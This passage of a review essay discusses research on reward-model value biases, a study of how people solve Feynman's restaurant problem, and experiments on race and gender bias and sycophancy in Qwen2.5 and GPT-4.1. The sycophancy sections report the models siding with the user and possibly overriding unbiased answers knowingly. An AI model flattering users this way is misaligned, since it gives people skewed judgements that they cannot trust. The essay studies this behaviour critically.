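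Puri and Prakash used the same learning rate, batch size and kind of fine-tuning as Christian and colleagues, training a small set of added parameters and leaving most of the original network unchanged. At that batch size, 1,000 pairs take about 63 steps, while the Skywork runs lasted 9,578, so the training method wasn't too weak to reverse a preference. The Skywork runs probably lacked pairs that set agency against communion. Nobody has yet added a thousand such pairs to see if the gap closes.

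Two of these studies also indicate that many of a chatbot's values form after pretraining. Bhatia and colleagues found that the same base model became more neutral on immigration after training on one set of example answers and more supportive after training on another. *where do llm values come from*, a study from the MATS programme for AI safety researchers, tracked 265 values through the training stages of Olmo-3-7B, an open model. The largest changes came with instruction tuning and Direct Preference Optimization, and very little changed in the final reinforcement learning stage. The split between agency and communion already appears in the pretrained models' log probabilities, but this finding may not extend to other values.

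### From word rankings to chatbots

Christian and colleagues say that the biases also appear in chatbots trained on these reward models, but they didn't train a chatbot. Rankings alone can't show whether the biases carry over. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can rank every pair of responses the same way and still produce different chatbots, because training also depends on how far apart the scores are.

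One-word answers may also be a poor guide to longer ones. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026), a co-author of the ICLR paper, found that reward models scored single words exclusive to African American Vernacular English (AAVE) above those exclusive to Standard American English. But full passages of reasoning in AAVE often lost reward, depending on the task and the model. This result is a reason for caution about the ICLR paper's method. A reward model that gives "freedom" a high score could still prefer a warm, family-minded reply when someone is deciding whether to move abroad.

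The nearest thing to a test on chatbots is *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the same conference. It uses a psychological model of politeness. In the task, a speaker has privately given someone's cake between one and five stars and must choose what to say about it. The choices show how much weight the speaker puts on being informative, being kind, and being seen to balance the two. The researchers trained chatbots from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with two preference datasets and two training methods, eight combinations in all, and estimated these weights throughout training.

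Murthy and colleagues found that the weights moved most in the first quarter of training, and that the choice of base model had a more lasting effect than the choice of data or method. Christian's training runs followed a very similar course. One training method was an exception in Murthy's study, bringing all four combinations of model and data to about the same value on one measure. The study also started from instruction-tuned models, so its result can't isolate the effect of pretraining either.

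Their study concerns a different route of inheritance. When they used a reward model, they used the same one for every chatbot, so the lasting differences came from the chatbots' own starting points. Their results for Qwen are also in some tension with Christian's. Qwen-based reward models favoured communion words most strongly, yet the Qwen chatbots put more weight on being informative than the Llama chatbots did, and generally less on being kind. The results don't contradict each other, because the model sizes and tasks differ, but they suggest that a high rank for "love" doesn't predict considerate behaviour.

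In practice the two routes may reinforce each other. *RewardBench 2* (2025), the successor to the RewardBench test, reports that chatbots performed significantly worse after training when the reward model's base differed from the chatbot's starting model. Developers therefore have a reason to build both from the same base. The chatbot's starting probabilities and the reward model's scores would then be biased in the same direction, and RLHF multiplies their effects.

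These findings all concern Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, which are old by the standards of late 2026. Fein and colleagues tested some newer reward models that share a training pipeline but have different bases (Llama 3.1 and Qwen3), but they didn't test for agency and communion. They also cite earlier evidence that reward models score responses from their own base model's lineage slightly higher, which suggests that the base matters for full responses too.

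### The case for starting with pretraining

Christian and colleagues conclude that reward models are "not a blank slate" and that work on safety and alignment must begin at pretraining. Their main argument is that pretraining uses many orders of magnitude more data than preference training, so a developer who relies on preference data to set a model's values is using a much smaller influence to correct a much larger one. They also cite studies in which filtering the pretraining data made models more resistant to attack, and one in which building human preferences into pretraining worked better than adding them afterwards.

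The experiments support a narrower version of this. The choice of base model affects a reward model's values, so anyone choosing between open base models should compare their values as well as their test scores, and the team's word lists are an easy way to start. The case for changing pretraining is weaker. A developer can filter out instructions for making weapons, but nobody knows which texts make one model favour freedom and another favour love, or what the right balance would be. And if 1,000 well-chosen pairs can reverse how a reward model scores medical advice, it may be far easier to measure an unwanted preference after pretraining and correct it then.

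## Studies of human choice and of bias in chat models

Christian describes RLHF as working backwards from people's choices to their values by inverting an implicit model of how people make decisions. His largest study of human choice began with a physicist's lunch.

### Feynman's restaurant problem

In the late 1970s, Richard Feynman was at a Thai restaurant with his friend Ralph Leighton, who couldn't decide between the ginger chicken, his favourite so far, and a dish that might be better. Feynman turned the dilemma into a mathematical problem and solved it on paper, but he never published it, and his notes did not clearly state the problem. According to Scientific American's *How math can help you decide what to order for dinner*, the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths first transcribed the notes in full in 2013, while he and Christian were researching a book. In *Resolving Feynman’s restaurant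 problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies*, Christian, Russek and Griffiths (2026) reconstructed the problem, proved that Feynman's answer is optimal, and tested how people approach it.

In their version, a visitor chooses each night between trying a new restaurant and returning to the best one so far. Each restaurant has a fixed quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the visitor learns it only by eating there. The aim is to maximize the total quality over the whole stay.

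Suppose n nights remain and the best restaurant so far has quality b. Staying with it every night gives a total of nb. The alternative is to try one new restaurant and then settle on the better of the two. The new restaurant is worth ½ on average tonight. It beats b with probability 1 − b, in which case its average quality is (1 + b)/2. Otherwise the visitor goes back to b. So the better of the two is worth, on average,

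b × b + (1 − b)(1 + b)/2 = (1 + b²)/2

on each of the other n − 1 nights. Staying and trying are equally good when

nb = ½ + (n − 1)(1 + b²)/2.

Multiplying by two and rearranging gives (n − 1)b² − 2nb + n = 0. For n above 1, the solution between 0 and 1 is

b = (n − √n)/(n − 1) = √n/(√n + 1).

The visitor should stay if b is above this threshold and try somewhere new if it is below. The threshold is 0.84 with 28 nights left and 0.5, the average quality of an unknown restaurant, on the last night. The equation considers only one trial ahead, which is enough because the threshold falls as the nights run out and the best restaurant so far can't get worse. A visitor with no reason to try a new place tonight therefore won't have one later.

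An example shows why models of choice matter for inferring values. A diner with four nights left should try an unknown restaurant if the best one so far scores below 2/3. If it scores 0.6, returning every night gives a total of 2.4, while trying one new restaurant and then settling on the better of the two gives an expected total of 2.54. Yet the unknown restaurant's expected quality is only 0.5, so an observer who assumed that people pick whatever they expect to enjoy most that night would wrongly conclude that the diner rates it above 0.6. A bored diner would make the same choice for a different reason. The example doesn't reveal an error in RLHF, because the paper doesn't apply its results to reward models, and an annotator comparing two finished answers isn't trying one out to improve later choices.

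### What 2,520 people did

The researchers recruited 2,520 people in the United States to play the game online for a bonus proportional to their score. Each person had 7, 14 or 28 nights in a city where restaurant scores followed one of four distributions, all with an average of 50. One was the uniform distribution that Feynman had assumed. Two others occasionally produced very high scores, and the fourth, called triangular, was weighted towards the top of a narrower range. Participants saw 84 sample scores and then played once, so they couldn't learn from earlier rounds.

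The game rarely tests anyone's threshold late in a stay. In the seven-night uniform version, only one person in 64 would reach the last night without finding a restaurant above 50, even if they tried a new one every night. The researchers therefore secretly capped the scores of new restaurants for part of the stay in six of every seven conditions, which kept participants searching for longer. The cap could also have affected the thresholds, because people who kept finding mediocre restaurants might reasonably have decided that the city was worse than the samples suggested.

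The researchers then estimated the score at which participants were equally likely to stay or explore. Feynman's threshold falls slowly at first and steeply at the end, but the participants' thresholds fell in a roughly straight line as the share of nights remaining shrank. Participants also set higher thresholds for the two distributions with occasional very high scores and lower ones for the triangular distribution, as the optimal rule does.

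Participants adjusted less successfully to the length of the stay. The optimal threshold depends on the number of nights left, so with half the nights remaining it is 0.79 for a 28-night stay and 0.73 for a 14-night stay. Participants' thresholds were instead lower in longer stays at the same share of nights remaining. The paper also describes the slope of the line as identical in all twelve combinations of distribution and length, but the evidence is mixed. One standard measure of model fit, which penalises extra parameters heavily, favoured a single slope, and another favoured separate slopes.

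In the first few nights, people explored more than the straight line predicts. Those who found an excellent restaurant right away often kept looking. In Nautilus' *Solving Feynman’s Formula for Eating Well, Parking Your Car*, Christian suggests that participants may not have fully believed the instructions and wanted to check the range of scores for themselves. If so, they were "solving a more complex version of the problem" than the one he set. The paper also points to inexperience, since this early bias did not appear in two earlier experiments, by Song and colleagues and by Sang and colleagues, in which people played repeatedly.

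Christian told Nautilus that people's simple method earned about 90% of the optimal score. He takes this as evidence for resource rationality, the idea that people make nearly the best use of limited time, information and computing power. The score is weak evidence, because an even simpler method does about as well. In the seven-night uniform version, the optimal rule earns about 4.91 on average. Trying three restaurants and then returning to the best one earns 4.5, or 92% of that, without using a threshold. The way people adapted to the four distributions is better evidence, because a fixed habit couldn't produce it.

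This result complicates Christian's original objection to the rationality assumption in AI. The participants did not maximise utility exactly, but a model that treated them as nearly rational planners following a simple rule would predict much of what they did. Such a model would not explain cravings or sour grapes, because the experiment assigned every restaurant its value and told people to maximise the total.

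### Asking a model to ignore race and gender

People also have to make decisions while setting aside something they know, such as a job applicant's race. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether chat models can do this. Matan Mazor, a research fellow at Oxford, had studied the same ability in people. Mazor, Firestone and Phillips, in *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, showed 1,001 adults the solution to a game of Battleship or Hangman and asked them to play as if they hadn't seen it. The participants imitated genuine play well, including the number of guesses needed, and other people couldn't tell the pretend games from genuine ones.

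Researchers can check a language model more directly by removing the information and asking the same question again. Christian and Mazor did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The results may not hold for current systems, because both models were old by late 2026 and the experiments asked for one-word answers, whereas many newer models reason at length before replying.

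For the first experiment they adapted 65 scenarios from an existing dataset, each requiring a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. "Yes" always favoured the person. Combining two genders with four races gave 520 prompts, and another 65 left out both. They had to rebuild the original dataset because its wording varied with race in 91% of the groups of prompts that should have matched. In one set about 60-year-old military recruits, the white woman was described as "elderly" and the Black woman as "young".

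The researchers measured each answer by its logit difference, the log of the odds of "yes" against "no". Race and gender information moved Qwen's answers by 1.34 logits on average, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 4, and GPT-4.1's by 3.85 logits, a factor of about 47. These averages count movement in either direction, so they don't measure favouritism towards a group. A separate analysis found that both models gave more positive answers about Black people and that Qwen also favoured women.

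Telling the models to disregard the information somewhat reduced the differences between groups but moved the answers further from those the models gave without it. The table gives the average distance from these blinded answers, in logits.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
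| Use only a redacted version, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67 logits without any instruction. When it was told to answer as if it didn't know the applicants' gender, it favoured women by 1.95 logits.

These distances can exaggerate the practical effect. A change from 99.9% to 99.999% in the probability of "yes" is 4.6 logits, but the decision is the same. Some of the extra distance could come from the added wording, since even a harmless sentence can shift a model's answer. The instructions also made Qwen more likely to say "yes" overall. This error affects every group, so comparing groups would not reveal it.

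In self-blinding, a model receives the answer that a fresh copy of itself gave to the redacted question. When Christian and Mazor supplied these answers, both models usually followed them. Their decisions were closer to the blinded ones than when they had no instruction, and the significant differences between groups disappeared. These results follow largely from the design, because the copy's answer can't depend on race or gender, so bias can return only when the model overrides it.

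The researchers also wrote the redactions for this test. A developer who already has a correctly redacted prompt could use the copy's answer directly. Self-blinding is more useful when the model must decide what to remove, but the two models did this unreliably. When given a tool for calling a copy and told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool about 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 24%. GPT-4.1's requests never stated the person's race or gender, but a third of them contained gendered pronouns, as did 78% of Qwen's.

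### Siding with the user

The second experiment tested for sycophancy. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, over matters such as an overhanging tree or a roommate's dirty dishes, and described each from both parties' points of view. Every prompt contained both accounts in full. For each dispute, they varied only which account the user claimed as "my side" and which came first, giving 240 prompts in total. The model had to answer "You" or "Them".

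When a party became the user, the log odds of the model siding with that party rose by an average of 16.10 for Qwen and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. If two sides had equally good cases and the effect was symmetrical, Qwen would favour the user by odds of about 3,100 to 1 and GPT-4.1 by about 107 to 1. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 favoured the other party in a minority of them.

Part of this effect may come from a preference for the word "You", or for the first option, rather than from sycophancy. The prompts always asked "with me or with them" and offered "You" before "Them", so either preference would look like sycophancy. Swapping the parties and the order of their accounts doesn't remove this problem, because "You" always means the user. A constant preference of about 8 logits for "You" would produce Qwen's entire result.

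Instructions barely reduced Qwen's shift, which stayed above 11 logits. Sycophancy or a fixed preference for a word could explain this equally well. A fixed preference is harder to reconcile with GPT-4.1's behaviour, because telling it not to be sycophantic produced a shift of 5.94 logits against the user. It overcorrected, but it was responding to the meaning of the instruction.

For self-blinding, the researchers replaced "my side" and "their side" with people labeled by random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q", and showed the model which person its copy had sided with. This reduced sycophancy much more than the instructions did but didn't eliminate it. GPT-4.1 followed its copy in 79% of cases overall, 83% when the copy had sided with the user and 76% when it hadn't.

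Qwen's reported rates were 94% and 89%, but the paper gives its overall rate as 85%. An overall rate can't be lower than both of the rates it combines, so either a figure is wrong or the figures cover different sets of prompts. The size of Qwen's gap is therefore uncertain.

### Is the remaining sycophancy deliberate?

Christian and Mazor conclude that both models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic". The models could see an unbiased answer and, in these tests, were told not to favour the user, yet they overrode that answer more often when it went against the user.

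GPT-4.1 overrode its copy's answer in 24% of the cases where the copy had sided against the user, but also in 17% of those where the copy had sided with the user. Sycophancy can't explain the 17%, so only the difference of seven percentage points is evidence of favouritism.

A small bias that the model doesn't recognise could produce that difference. Suppose the copy's answer shifts the model by 1.37 logits towards the same verdict, and a remaining bias towards the user adds 0.22 when the copy sides with the user and subtracts 0.22 when it doesn't. The model would then follow its copy 83% of the time in the first case and 76% in the second, as GPT-4.1 did. The calculation ignores differences between disputes, but it shows that the model could produce this pattern without deciding to ignore the copy.

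The answer words are another possible cause. Following a copy that sided with the user means answering "You", so any bias toward that word would raise the first rate and lower the second. The models also had to identify which lettered person was the user, and a model that failed to do so might default to "You". An experiment could separate these explanations by using letters throughout and stating elsewhere that the user is Person Q, for example. Asking the models to explain their overrides would also help, although such explanations aren't always accurate.

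The method provides a record of the redacted prompt, the copy's answer and the final decision. Anyone can read it and see where the decision differs from the copy's answer, which makes overrides easy to find and investigate, whatever their cause.

The sycophancy results also fit earlier evidence that training on users' preferences encourages models to agree with users. But Christian and Mazor tested only finished chat models, so they can't tell how much of the effect came from that training. Measuring this requires comparing models before and after it.

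### Chat training and human behaviour

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, but to study a different question, how well language models predict what people do. Christian is one of several dozen authors, many of whom contributed data from their own experiments. The resulting collection, Psych-201, contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. Its list of studies includes one labelled "christian2025resolving", which is apparently the restaurant experiment.

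Each record is a transcript of one person's session, including the instructions and everything the person saw and did. The researchers gave the transcripts to models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families and measured how much probability each model assigned to the person's actual responses. They compared pretrained models with versions that had gone through post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

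In almost every comparison the pretrained model predicted people better. The average effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. These effects are well below the 0.2 that psychologists conventionally call small, but they were consistent across model families and sizes. The gaps were largest in experiments on reasoning and on language.

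This may be partly because post-trained models put more probability on their top answer, which leaves too little for the other choices people make. But Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models also predicted people's choices correctly less often. Greater certainty alone can't explain that, because it would leave a model's top answer unchanged.

For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Pretrained models became better at predicting people over the same period, so the growing gap doesn't by itself mean that newer chat models predict people worse than older ones. Telling the models a participant's age, nationality, education and other details made almost no difference, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02.

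The study doesn't show how much of this is due to RLHF, because the researchers compared models only before and after all of post-training. Olmo's intermediate versions would allow a stage-by-stage comparison, like the one for values in the MATS study. Post-training doesn't necessarily make prediction worse. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of experiments, predicted people better than its starting model, even on new kinds of task (d = 0.28).

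A less human-like model is also not necessarily a worse match for human values. People make mistakes in reasoning tests, but they generally want a chatbot to get the answer right. The loss of human-likeness matters more when developers use a chat model in place of people, as they now do for most preference labels. However, Psych-201 measures how well models predict people's behaviour in experiments, and nobody has shown that a model's score on it predicts how well its labels match human ones.
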